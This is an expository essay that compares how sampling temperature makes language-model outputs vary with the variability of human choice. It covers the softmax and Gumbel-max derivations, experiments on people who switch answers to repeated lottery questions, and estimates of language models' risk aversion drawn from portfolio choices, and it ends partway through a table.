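# Sampling temperature in language models and the variability of human choice

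## What temperature does, and what it would mean for a model to vary as people do

Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the text that a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces. At a temperature near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time someone asks it the same question. At a higher temperature, its answers differ from one attempt to the next. People also make different choices from the same options on different occasions, which economists and psychologists call stochastic choice. For example, someone who prefers one of two job offers on Monday may prefer the other on Friday without having learned anything new.

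Researchers often treat variation in a model's answers as comparable to variation in people's. They sample a model many times to measure how strongly it favours an option or its confidence in a fact, and some use the samples in place of answers from many people. Whether this makes sense depends on how closely a model's variation resembles a person's. An obvious reason for doubt is that part of the model's variation comes from random numbers the software draws while generating text, and a person answering a question does nothing that plainly corresponds to that.

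### From scores to words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network takes in the text so far and computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which runs to tens of thousands of entries. Logits can be any numbers at all, negative ones included, so they need converting before they can serve as probabilities. The softmax rule does the conversion:

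P(i) = exp(u_i / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T)

Here u_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the terms add up to one. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

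Suppose a prompt asks for a one-token answer, A or B, and all other tokens have a negligible chance. The probability of the leading option is then 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is the gap between the two logits and T is the temperature. With a gap of 2, the leading option is drawn 98% of the time at T = 0.5, 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. With a gap of zero, each option is drawn half the time at every positive temperature.

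| Logit gap | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 62% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 73% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 92% |

Doubling the temperature T has the same effect as halving the gap between tokens' logits. As T falls towards zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. In practice, "temperature zero" means greedy decoding, in which the software always picks that token. As T grows without limit, all tokens in the vocabulary become equally likely and the output turns to gibberish.

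Temperature never removes a token altogether, which causes trouble in long texts. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a model whose implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3%. Over 500 tokens, the software is almost certain to draw at least one of them, and the text that follows builds on the mistake. The usual remedy is top-p truncation. After applying the temperature, the software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (0.9, say), discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. This can matter a good deal even with only two options. Take the gap of 2 again, with p at 0.9. At T = 1, the leading option has 88%, which falls short of 0.9, so the other option stays in and keeps its 12%. At T = 0.5, the leading option has 98%, so the other is discarded and the answer never varies. Temperature and top-p are both what engineers call decoding settings,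 and a researcher who reports only the temperature has not shown how much the answers could vary by chance.

Even at temperature zero, a model on a real server can give different outputs for the same prompt. The number of other requests being processed changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab (2025) generated 1,000 completions of one prompt from a large Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, identical for the first 102 tokens. When the arithmetic no longer depended on the server's load, all 1,000 completions were the same.

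### The draw as added noise

There is another way to carry out the softmax draw, and it brings the comparison with people into focus. Give each token a random bonus, add the bonus to the token's logit, and take the token with the highest total:

total_i = u_i + T · g_i

The g_i are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use to model the largest of many random quantities. Each token is then chosen with exactly its softmax probability.

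Dividing every total by T does not change which is highest, so we can compare the numbers s_i + g_i, where s_i = u_i / T. A standard Gumbel number falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). The chance that all the rival totals fall below x is a product of terms like this, so their exponents add. Multiplying by the density of token i's own total at x gives e^(s_i) · e^(−x) · exp(−S·e^(−x)), where S is the sum of e^(s_j) over all tokens. Integrating over x gives e^(s_i) / S, which is the softmax rule. The version of the proof in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) assumes that no option has zero probability, so after top-p truncation the result covers the tokens that survive.

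Economists would call this a random utility model, in which each option's value is a fixed part plus a random part and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster (2026) argue in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that the match is exact, with the logits as the fixed part and the temperature as the scale of the random part. Daniel McFadden published the same formula in 1974, and recalled in Access Magazine that he had drawn on earlier work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce.

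The formula does not specify where the randomness comes from, and its users have disagreed about this. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) explains that the psychological reading of Thurstone's and Luce's models treats individual choice as inherently probabilistic. McFadden instead treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know about the person and the options.

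Neither reading fits a language model, because the random part is a set of numbers from a generator, and whoever runs the model sets their scale. The fixed part, which an econometrician studying people has to infer from their choices, can be read directly in any model whose internals are open. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses the Gumbel method because it "decouples sampling from the model's representations". The network supplies the scores, the noise is a separate input, and the only remaining step is to find the maximum. The noise can also be replayed, whereas nobody can rerun a person's decision with the same noise. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a setting in SGLang, a program for running language models, that fixes the starting point of the random numbers for each request, so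 that the same question gets the same answer even at temperatures above zero.

So the draw is injected noise, but its effect on a one-token choice depends heavily on the gap between the options. With a gap of 2 at T = 1, the trailing option is chosen only when its bonus exceeds the leader's by more than 2, which happens in 12% of draws. With a gap of 5, it is chosen in fewer than 1%. The frequency of choosing A, plotted against the gap, forms a smooth S-shaped curve that is close to 50% when the gap is near zero and nearly flat at both ends. Human choice data often have much the same shape, but this resemblance alone does not show that the model hesitates where a person would.

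That inference is bad because the curve follows from the formula alone. If a spreadsheet adds Gumbel noise to scores for ten restaurants and picks the highest total, its choices will vary between close competitors and settle reliably on a clear favourite. This is no evidence that the spreadsheet chooses as a diner does. The flattening near indifference would appear whatever the network had learned, as long as it produced logits.

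Sampled answers contain information as well as noise. The random numbers used in sampling are unrelated to the question, but the gap between the options' scores depends on the question and comes from training. If a model splits 50–50 on one question and 99–1 on another at the same temperature, the difference comes from the gaps, not the random number generator. The interesting evidence is which questions have small gaps.

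All of this holds for a single token. When a model first writes out a reasoning trace, the text it generates before its final answer, every token is sampled, and each one changes the logits of those that follow. The temperature may then influence the answer mostly by changing the course of the reasoning, and no simple formula connects it to the final choice. Some evidence suggests that the connection is loose in practice. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) fitted a softmax model to the choices of two older systems, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its sensitivity parameter runs from zero, where choice is uniformly random, to infinity, where the chooser always maximizes expected utility. Each system faced two tasks, one about insurance claims and one about gambles on urns, at several temperatures. If sampling temperature were just the inverse of this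 sensitivity, changing the temperature should have changed the estimated sensitivity in all four combinations of system and task. Helzner detected a structured effect in two of them and did not claim one in the other two. The study is mainly a test of the method, so the exact count matters little.

### Three places where variation can come from

Suppose we collect a hundred answers to a question, seventy for A and thirty for B. What this split means depends on how the answers were produced.

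They may all come from one model with one fixed prompt. In that case the split is within-prompt variability, which the decoding settings control. Greedy decoding removes it, apart from the rounding differences on busy servers.

Choices may also vary because the prompt has changed, with the options in a different order or the question in different words. This changes the logits themselves, so lowering the temperature will not remove the variation. Suppose a model favours whichever option is listed first, by a logit gap of 1. At temperature zero it always picks the first option, so its answer to each prompt is constant, but across both orders it picks A exactly half the time. At T = 1 it picks A in 73% of draws when A is first and in 27% when A is second, which again averages to a half. Someone who saw only the average would think the model was indifferent between A and B, but it has a position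 effect, a change in choice caused by the order or label of the options and not by their content. Buchanan and Foster found instabilities of this sort in real models. Moving an option within the menu could change its measured value, and adding a third option that was plainly worse than both others could change the strength of preference between those two.

Finally, the hundred answers may come from a hundred people. This is between-person variability, which can exist even if nobody wavers. Suppose that in one population seventy people always say A and thirty always say B, while in another each person says A with probability 0.7 and B otherwise. Asking each person once wouldn't distinguish these populations, but asking twice easily would, provided the second answer doesn't depend on the first. Everyone in the first population would repeat their answer, compared with only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²)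 in the second.

McFadden's best-known forecast was about shares of this kind. Before the Bay Area's BART rail system opened, his team predicted that it would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. He conceded that the success was partly luck, because the team had misjudged how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus. The forecast only needed tastes to vary across commuters, each of whom could have had a settled preference. Sampling one model a hundred times resembles asking one person a hundred times, so treating the samples as the answers of a hundred people requires a further argument.

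### Five questions for the comparison

"Varies as people do" is too vague to test, so it helps to break it into five questions, which can have different answers for the same model.

*Does choice vary more when the options are closer in value?* If "value" means the logit, the answer for one-token choices is yes by arithmetic, so it is not evidence that the model varies as people do. The question is a real test only if value is measured independently of the logits, for example by the sums of money on offer. The network then passes only if the logit gaps shrink as the sums get closer, which they might not.

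*Does choice vary on the items that people find hard?* A hard choice is one in which no option is clearly better for the chooser, which is different from the options being close in value. Two identical tins of soup have the same value and nobody agonizes over them, while a choice between a career abroad and a sick parent at home may stay hard even if the salary goes up. The softmax rule doesn't ensure that the gaps between a model's logits will be small on the dilemmas that trouble people. They could be large there and small on trivial choices. Finding that a model's choices vary on hard items would therefore be stronger evidence that it varies as people do than finding that they vary when options are close in value.

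A model's repeated choices are independent if each question starts a fresh conversation and the settings stay the same. Aboulalaâ stresses that the random number behind each draw is independent of all the others. Within one conversation, the choices are no longer independent, because the network computes each answer from text that includes the earlier ones. People are always in something like this second situation, because they may remember their earlier answers and an experimenter cannot erase that memory between trials.

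*Can the variation be read as a mix of coherent rankings?* On this reading, the chooser has a stock of complete rankings of the options, draws one on each occasion, and takes the available option it places highest. Suppose three rankings are equally likely: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Then A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. The majority choices form a cycle even though each ranking is coherent. But no single ranking can put A over B, B over C and C over A, so each satisfies at most two of the three, and the three frequencies can never add up to more than 2. A chooser who took A over B, B over C and C over A nine times in ten each would have a total of 2.7, which no mix of rankings could produce. A language model facing one fixed menu in one prompt again fits automatically, because the Gumbel totals rank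 all the options on every draw. Testing the idea requires comparing choices across prompts, where the logits can change.

In deliberate randomization, a person prefers a mix to any single option and varies her choices to get it. She might want to be unpredictable to an opponent, or to hedge between two options she cannot compare. The randomness in a sampled token is not evidence of such a preference, since the operator could turn it off without changing the network. A model could still have a target mix, for instance because the prompt asks for one, but it would then need logits that produce that mix at the current temperature. If the model answers A or B in one token, choosing A 70% of the time at T = 1 requires A's logit to exceed B's by about 0.85. If the operator lowers the temperature to 0.5 and the logits stay the same, the model chooses A 84% of the time.

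## People who answer the same hard question several times

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015), Agranov and Ortoleva credit the first report of stochastic choice to Amos Tversky, who in 1969 showed people ten pairs of gambles twenty times each, with other questions in between. Later experiments mostly kept the repetitions apart too, so that people would treat each one as a new question. But this design doesn't show why people switch. Someone who picks a different gamble half an hour later may be in a different mood, may have misjudged one of the gambles, or may have decided to try the other one.

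Agranov and Ortoleva asked people the same question three times in a row and told them in advance that it would be repeated. Moods rarely change within seconds, and someone who has just compared two gambles has little reason to compare them again. If people still give different answers, they may well be doing it on purpose.

### Ten pairs of lotteries

The subjects were 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round they chose between two lotteries that paid tokens according to the roll of a four-sided die, with 20 tokens worth a dollar. In three of the ten pairs, one lottery dominated the other, paying at least as much on every face of the die and more on some. In three "easy" pairs, neither lottery dominated but one was clearly better, and four "hard" pairs had no obvious winner. These labels were guided by a pilot experiment in which most people quickly chose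 the same lottery on easy pairs, but split almost evenly and took a long time on hard ones.

In the first part of the session, each pair of lotteries came up four times over 40 rounds, spaced well apart. Participants were told only that some questions might recur. On one of the four occasions, they could also pay one token to have the computer toss a simulated coin between the two lotteries. After an unrelated investment task, seven of the pairs returned, each three times in a row, and this time participants were told that the questions would repeat.

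Subjects received no feedback along the way, and the computer paid them for one randomly chosen round from these two parts. If it had paid them for every round, choosing each lottery some of the time would have been an ordinary way to spread risk. Because it paid for only one, alternating between two lotteries just gave subjects some chance of ending up with either.

These are the results for the seven pairs that appeared in both parts. A subject "switched" if their three answers, excluding the round with the coin, were not all the same.

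| Type | Lottery 1 (tokens) | Lottery 2 (tokens) | Gap in expected value | Switched, spread out | Switched, in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominated | 98, 98, 98, 98 | 103, 103, 103, 103 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Easy | 23, 23, 30, 30 | 5, 5, 5, 31 | 15 | 3% | 1% |
| Easy | 12, 14, 16, 96 | 85, 85, 85, 85 | 50.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Hard | 38, 38, 38, 77 | 16, 16, 94, 94 | 7.25 | 39% | 48% |
| Hard | 10, 10, 90, 90 | 32, 45, 45, 56 | 5.5 | 45% | 45% |
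| Hard | 6, 84, 105, 200 | 54, 60, 117, 135 | 7.25 | 48% | 33% |
| Hard | 13, 30, 51, 81 | 19, 32, 38, 86 | 0 | 51% | 38% |

When the repetitions were spread out, 90% of subjects switched on at least one pair. When they came in a row, 71% did, almost always on hard pairs. These totals are higher than the figures for single pairs because they count anyone who switched even once. On any given hard pair, between a third and a half of subjects switched, compared with the 75% expected if everyone had tossed a fair coin for each answer.

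The same people tended to switch in both parts. Agranov and Ortoleva found that 61% of subjects switched in both, 23% switched only when the repetitions were spread out, and 6% never switched. They also found that 29% paid for the coin at least once, again mostly on hard pairs.

Three short follow-ups, which each asked one question three times in a row, suggest that people also switch answers on larger gambles and other kinds of choices. With stakes ten times higher, 13 of 26 students at the California Institute of Technology switched on one of the hard pairs. At the University of California, Irvine, 34% of 47 students switched between two payment schedules ($12 today and $10 in two weeks, or $3 today and $22 in two weeks). Of another 57 students there, 42% switched between an equal split among three people and a split with a larger total that left one person with $1.

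### Three explanations

One explanation is that tastes shift. The random part of a random utility model then represents changes in what a person likes best, caused by her mood, her recent thoughts or other things the experimenter cannot see. Agranov and Ortoleva also assume that her tastes stay fixed while she answers the same question several times in a row. She should then switch only when the repetitions are far apart. She should also never pay for the coin toss, because when she chooses, she either prefers one lottery or is indifferent, and a toss isn't worth a token in either case.

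Another explanation is that people's tastes are stable but their decisions are noisy, so they sometimes fail to choose what they prefer. Agranov and Ortoleva assume that people don't gather new evidence about a question they have just answered. Under that assumption, noise, too, makes people switch answers only when the repetitions are spread out.

The remaining explanation is that people randomize deliberately. Mark Machina suggested in 1985 that people might have stable preferences and still prefer a mix of two lotteries to either one alone. Standard expected utility theory rules this out, because under it the value of a mix is the average of the values of its parts, which cannot exceed the value of the better part.

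Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger, Ortoleva and Riella proposed a model of cautious stochastic choice that could explain why people vary their answers. The chooser is unsure how to weigh risks, so she has several utility functions. She works out the sure amount that would be as good as the lottery under each function, then values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts. Suppose one utility function makes lottery A worth 40 tokens and lottery B worth 30, while another makes A worth 30 and B worth 40. The cautious chooser values both at 30. A half-and-half mix is worth strictly between 30 and 40 under either function, so even its lower value is above 30, and she prefers the mix. If no mix is on the menu, she can make one by varying her answers.

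| Explanation | Switching when spread out | Switching in a row | Choosing a dominated lottery | Paying for the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting tastes | Yes | No | Never | Never |
| Noise in deciding | Yes | No | Sometimes | Possible |
| Deliberate randomization | Yes | Yes | Never | Possible |

Only deliberate randomization predicts what most subjects did. Its link with the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices in which people give certainty more weight than expected utility theory allows, also gives it some support. The cautious model implies that people who randomize should also tend to show this pattern, because a sure amount is worth the same under every utility function and the chooser's pessimism lowers the value of risky options only. A quarter of the subjects showed the pattern, and they were somewhat more likely to change their answers when a question was repeated in a row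 (a correlation of 0.22).

But the two "No" entries in the table depend on the added assumptions. Agranov and Ortoleva accept that their data do not rule out a model in which a person's tastes receive a new random shock at every question, even when the person knows the questions are identical. To judge how plausible this model is, it helps to consider what noise in deciding might be.

### How evidence builds up to a choice

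The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. At each instant the person gets a small signal about which option is better and adds it to the total. The signal has a constant part, the drift v, and a random part of size s. The drift is larger when the options are further apart in value. The person keeps thinking until the total reaches +a, when she takes one option, or −a, when she takes the other.

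If the first option is the better one, drift pulls the total towards +a, but a run of misleading signals may carry it to −a first. The probability that she chooses the better option is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va / s²))

and the mean time she takes to decide is

(a / v) · tanh(va / s²)

Both results have short proofs. If X is the running total, the average value of exp(−2vX/s²) stays the same over time because the effects of drift and noise cancel exactly. It equals 1 at the start, where X is zero, so it also averages 1 at the end, where X is either a or −a. This gives P·exp(−2va/s²) + (1 − P)·exp(2va/s²) = 1, and solving for P gives the first formula. For the second, the average final position is a·P − a·(1 − P), which equals a·tanh(va/s²). Since the total drifts at speed v, its average final position is also v times the mean decision time, and dividing by v gives the result.

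The table below sets a and s to 1. The times are fractions of the mean time for two options of equal value.

| Drift v | Chance of choosing the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2.5 | 99.3% | 0.39 |

The percentages match those of the softmax rule for logit gaps of 0, 1, 2 and 5 at a temperature of 1. The two formulas have the same form, with 2va/s² in place of the gap divided by the temperature, so the choices alone cannot show which mechanism produced them. A person who moves her boundaries further out becomes more consistent, as a language model does at a lower temperature, but she also takes longer to decide. Wherever she sets them, she takes longest over the choices on which she is least consistent. A language model, however, uses the same amount of computation for a one-token answer whether the gap is 0 or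 5.

People take longer over hard choices. Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects took a median of 10 seconds to answer a hard pair the first time they saw it, compared with 4 seconds for easy pairs and 5 for pairs with a dominant lottery. This is weak support for the model, because pairs were classified as hard partly on the basis of slow answers in the pilot.

Response times for repeated questions are more informative. In the second part, subjects had already met each hard pair four times, yet they still took a median of 7 seconds to answer when it reappeared. They then answered the two immediate repetitions in about 2 seconds each, roughly the time it takes to move the mouse and click. The average time for a second answer in a row was 2.6 seconds on hard pairs and 1.9 on easy ones, whereas hard pairs should have remained much slower if subjects had been building up evidence afresh.

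These quick answers suggest that people decided what to do when they first saw the question and then did it. Two assistants who did not know the purpose of the study classified the explanations that subjects wrote afterwards. They agreed on how to classify 52 subjects who had switched answers when the question was repeated in a row. Of these, 41 said they had switched on purpose, six had changed their minds and one was indifferent. About 70% of the 41 mentioned hedging, diversification or the riskiness of the options. One wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try".

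Such reports deserve some caution, because people often give reasons for their behaviour that they thought of only later. The experiment may also have prompted the behaviour, since someone told that the same question will come three times may suppose that the experimenter wants variety. That would not explain why people vary their answers only on hard pairs, unless they try to please the experimenter only when they give up little by switching.

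### Hard questions or close ones

If people switched because of noise or to oblige the experimenter, they would switch more when the options are closer in value. Agranov and Ortoleva thought they had evidence against any explanation that predicts this. They used the investment task to estimate each subject's attitude to risk, then calculated the difference in utility for that subject between the two lotteries in each pair. The "hard" label predicted switching much better than this difference did.

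Within the hard pairs, the distance never accounted for more than about 3% of the variation in switching across 312 combinations of subject and pair. People switched less at larger distances when the distance was calculated with one form of utility function, but there was no detectable effect with plain expected values. The effect also disappeared among the 35 subjects who were risk-averse and did not show the Allais paradox, the group whose utilities the method should capture best.

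But this test could easily have missed a real effect. The four pairs had only three different gaps in expected value, all of them small, and a single investment decision is a crude measure of attitude to risk. Among the 30 subjects who had invested everything, and whom the analysis therefore treated as risk-neutral, each extra token in the gap lowered the chance of switching on a hard pair by about 3 percentage points when the repetitions were spread out and by 2 when they came in a row.

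Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues make a more basic objection in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (2025). The gaps in expected value run from 0 to 7.25 tokens on the hard pairs and from 15 to about 60 on the easy ones, with nothing in between, so any pair labelled "hard" is already known to have options close in value. Pairs were also classed as hard in the pilot because answers were slow and choices divided, and closeness in value is known to produce both. A regression that includes the label may therefore leave nothing for the size of the gap to explain.

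To add pairs of intermediate difficulty, they gave 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs, including the original seven, and asked about each pair four times at scattered points. They estimated utilities from answers to another 20 pairs. People contradicted themselves in 50% of cases on the old hard pairs, 1.5% on the old easy pairs and 16% on the 30 new pairs, most of which were of intermediate difficulty. Answers were more consistent for pairs with a larger average difference in utility, with a correlation of 0.71 across the 37 pairs.

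So closeness matters, though the original experiment was poorly suited to detecting it, but it may not be all that makes a choice hard. When Alós-Ferrer and colleagues looked at the original seven pairs in their own data, the distance in utility explained 8% of the variation in consistency. Adding the hard label, along with one for the dominated pair, raised this to 25%. If the hard label were only a rough version of the distance, we might expect it to add little. It could still add this much because the estimates of utility are noisy. Switching may also fall off steeply near indifference and then level out, a pattern that a two-way label captures better than a straight line. But the label may also reflect something about hard choices that the distance leaves out.

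Two pairs of options suggest that switching depends on more than the difference in expected value. In the original experiment, nobody ever switched on the dominated pair, a sure 98 tokens against a sure 103, where the difference is 5. But 45% of subjects switched on the hard pair with 10 or 90 tokens on one side and 32 to 56 on the other, where the difference is 5.5. A model that adds the same amount of noise to every option's value would predict similar behaviour on both pairs.

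Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to models that put the noise in the person's attitude to risk instead. No attitude to risk makes 98 tokens better than 103, but a small change in attitude can reverse the order of two lotteries when one is safer and the other pays more. On this account, people waver when the options are good in different ways, so closeness in value is only part of what makes a choice hard.

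### Separating intended from unintended switching

If people switch to get a mix they want, the mix they would choose openly should resemble the one in their repeated answers. To test this, the Zurich experiment had each student go through the 37 pairs again after the repeated choices and, for each one, choose an urn of four balls, with each ball standing for one of the two lotteries. The urns offered every proportion that four repeated choices could produce, from none out of four to all four.

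Students chose an urn containing a mix of lotteries in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total. The mix matched the proportions in their earlier choices in only 15% of these cases, and in 61% the student had given the same answer all four times. In about half of the cases where a student had contradicted herself, she later chose an urn with only one lottery in it.

Even a person who wants an even mix and picks at random each time will take each lottery exactly twice in four choices only 37.5% of the time. For a three-to-one mix, the figure is 42%. A population of perfect randomizers would therefore have matched their urns in about 40% of cases and failed the paper's statistical test of whether matches outnumbered mismatches. Still, 15% is far below 40%, so most of the switching in this experiment cannot have been an attempt to carry out the mixes that people chose openly.

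In two further experiments, the same team measured how often people hand a choice over to chance. In one, 225 people recruited online could choose a free coin toss as a third option. The team halved all the payoffs in half of the rounds, which brought the options closer together, and use of the coin rose from 4.7% to 5.5% of choices. The team takes this as causal evidence that people randomize more when they are nearer to indifference. But halving the payoffs also makes the decision less important, so some people may have used the coin more because they cared less. The rise was larger on the easy pairs, where the gap between the options is wide even when halved, which fits this second explanation.

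In the other experiment, 221 people could use a coin that was sometimes free and sometimes cost up to 50 pence. They used it in 12% of choices when it was free and 4.5% when it was not. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that paying to randomize is rare. Yet 56 of the 221, or 25%, paid at least once, close to the 29% in the original study. The papers' conclusions differ more than their results, which both show a minority of people occasionally paying for a coin.

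Researchers still disagree about what it means when people change their answers to a question repeated several times in a row. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept this switching as convincing evidence that some people like to randomize once the opportunity is made obvious. But they argue that this does not explain ordinary inconsistency, when people have not been told that a question will be repeated. They also doubt that the quick second and third answers show that people planned their choices, because familiar lotteries take less time to read.

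Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, looked for signs of a plan in participants' mouse movements. They repeated the original design with 49 students at the University of Southern California and measured how far the cursor strayed from a straight line on its way to the chosen lottery. A more curved path suggests that the participant was also drawn to the other lottery. Of the students, 84% switched when the repetitions were spread out and 65% when they came in a row.

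When the repetitions were spread out, the paths were as curved the third time as the first, but when they came in a row, the paths were much straighter after the first answer. We would expect this straightening if people decide once and then act on the decision. Adamo and Coricelli interpret the pattern for spread-out repetitions as deliberate too, a way of balancing choices over the session, but we would see the same pattern if people compared the lotteries afresh each time and the comparison was noisy.

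Their other results are some evidence that the two kinds of switching have different causes. On the hard pairs, students who switched when the repetitions were spread out were no more likely than others to switch when the repetitions came in a row. Twelve students switched on dominated pairs when the repetitions were spread out, which looks like error, but nobody did when they came in a row. With 49 students, however, the lack of correlation could be due to chance. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, found a modest link between the two kinds of switching on hard pairs among 109 students in Rome.

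The Rome experiment used new lotteries and tried to measure each component. On hard pairs, 38% of decisions differed from the student's reference choice when the repetitions were scattered and 27% when they were consecutive. On easy pairs, the figures were 34% and 20%. Manghi and colleagues attribute the drop to inattention and other noise, and treat most of the remaining switching as deliberate. That assumption may not hold, because people who remember their last answer may repeat it just to be consistent, which would reduce switching across consecutive repetitions even if noise played no part.

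In these figures, people switched almost as often on easy pairs as on hard ones. Manghi and colleagues conclude that difficulty does not drive switching, and they attribute it instead to conflicts between eye-catching features, such as the chance of winning nothing and the chance of winning the top prize. But the options in their easy pairs differed in expected value by only 0, 2.5 or 5 units, compared with 1.25 to 2.5 in the hard pairs. Without the wide value gaps of the original experiment, most of the difference in switching between easy and hard pairs disappeared, much as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues would predict.

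### Measuring how hard a choice is

These experiments all identify hard choices by different signs, including slow answers, disagreement among people and inconsistency within one person. Disagreement is an especially indirect sign, since people with settled tastes can disagree too. In *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) mathematically examine three other possible measures: how random a person's choices are, how confident she is of having chosen the better option, and how well she understands the problem, which they define as the payoff she can expect from her choices.

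In Chambers and colleagues' model, a person does not know exactly what two options are worth to her. She receives a noisy signal about their values, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the option that then looks better. A harder problem gives her a different kind of signal. Chambers and colleagues prove that the three measures are in general unrelated, so a problem can be harder than another by two of them and easier by the third.

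For example, suppose two options differ in value by $1 in 80% of cases and by $100 in the other 20%, and either option is equally likely to be the better one. Ann can always tell which is better when $1 is at stake but has to guess when $100 is. Beth can always tell when $100 is at stake but has to guess when $1 is. Ann chooses the better option 90% of the time and Beth only 60%. Ann also guesses less often and is more confident on average, because randomness and confidence depend on how often a person is wrong. But understanding depends on how much the mistakes cost, and Ann's cost her $10 per choice on average, while Beth's cost her 40 cents.

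The three measures agree under certain restrictions on the signals, and some familiar models of choice, including logit models, satisfy those restrictions. So a researcher who assumes a logit curve has in effect assumed that frequent switching means poor understanding. Confidence and understanding also coincide in tasks that pay a fixed reward for a correct answer, as many laboratory tests of perception do. Lottery choices don't meet this condition, because some mistakes cost more than others.

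The theory also assumes that each choice is independent of the earlier ones. This may be roughly true when the repetitions are scattered and people have forgotten their earlier answers. But a person who has been told that the question will come three times can plan all three answers at once, and her switching may then reflect the mix she wants more than how hard she found the choice.

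## Portfolio choices answered in a single token

Researchers can directly read the score that an open-weight language model gives each option, because anyone can download and inspect the model. With people, experimenters must estimate these scores from choices. Buchanan and Foster read models' scores to measure how the models trade financial return against risk.

Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models a series of choices between two portfolios. Each portfolio came with an expected annual return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely returns spread around their average. The prompt ended with the words "I choose Option", and the model supplied a single token, A or B. For seven open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, Buchanan and Foster read the logits of the two labels directly. The other five were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and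 Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose developers keep the internals private. For these they mostly counted answers sampled at a temperature of 1 without top-p truncation. They asked every question in a new session.

Expected returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. To estimate attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster used only pairs in which the portfolio with the higher return was also the riskier one. When one portfolio has both a higher return and lower risk, everyone who dislikes risk should pick it, so the choice doesn't show how strongly they dislike it. Buchanan and Foster showed each pair twice, swapping the labels the second time.

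### From portfolios to logits

Buchanan and Foster assume that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ has the utility

V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ²

R is the average squared return, and it grows with risk. The number β measures risk aversion. A chooser with β at zero cares only about expected return, and the larger β is, the more return the chooser gives up to avoid risk.

Suppose one portfolio has a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%, and a riskier one has 14% and 35%. Their values of R are 289 and 1,421. The riskier portfolio has 6 more points of return and 1,132 more of R, so its utility is higher if β is below 6/1,132, or about 0.0053. All twelve models had positive estimates of β, from about 0.003 for the two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. The Qwen models should therefore favour the riskier portfolio here, and Ministral the safer one.

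How reliably they do so depends on another number, κ (kappa), which converts utility into logits. The logit of an option is κV plus a constant that is the same for both options and so cancels. The softmax rule then gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(V_A − V_B) / T))

For the two portfolios above, the estimates imply the following choices at a temperature of 1. (The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.)

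| Model | β | κ | Utility gap in favour of the riskier portfolio | Logit gap | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.311 | 2.5 | 0.79 | 69% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 1.482 | 0.9 | 1.40 | 80% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.098 | −6.9 | −0.67 | 34% |

Gemma chooses the riskier portfolio more often than Qwen does, even though its utility function assigns the two portfolios closer values. This is because a one-unit difference in utility shifts Gemma's logits almost five times as much as Qwen's.

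When the logits are available, regressing the logit gap on the differences in μ and R across all the pairs gives both κ and β. The slope on μ is κ and the slope on R is −κβ, so β is the negative of the R slope divided by the μ slope. Temperature doesn't affect the result, because the software applies it only after the network has produced the logits.

Sampled answers contain less information. In the formula for P(A), κ and T appear only as the ratio κ/T, so a model with twice the κ at twice the temperature would choose A with the same probability, and no number of samples can separate κ from T. Risk aversion, β, can still be estimated because it is a ratio of two slopes and the temperature divides both. Buchanan and Foster could also recover κ for the private models, since they had set the temperature. Someone studying a chatbot whose temperature the company sets and does not disclose could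 estimate β but not κ.

### The same temperature, different amounts of noise

The estimates of κ vary widely, so temperature poorly predicts how noisy a model's choices will be. Suppose one portfolio gives 2 more units of utility than another, roughly what an extra 2 percentage points of return would add at the same risk.

| Model | κ | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 99.7% | 95% | 81% |
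| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 93% | 78% | 65% |
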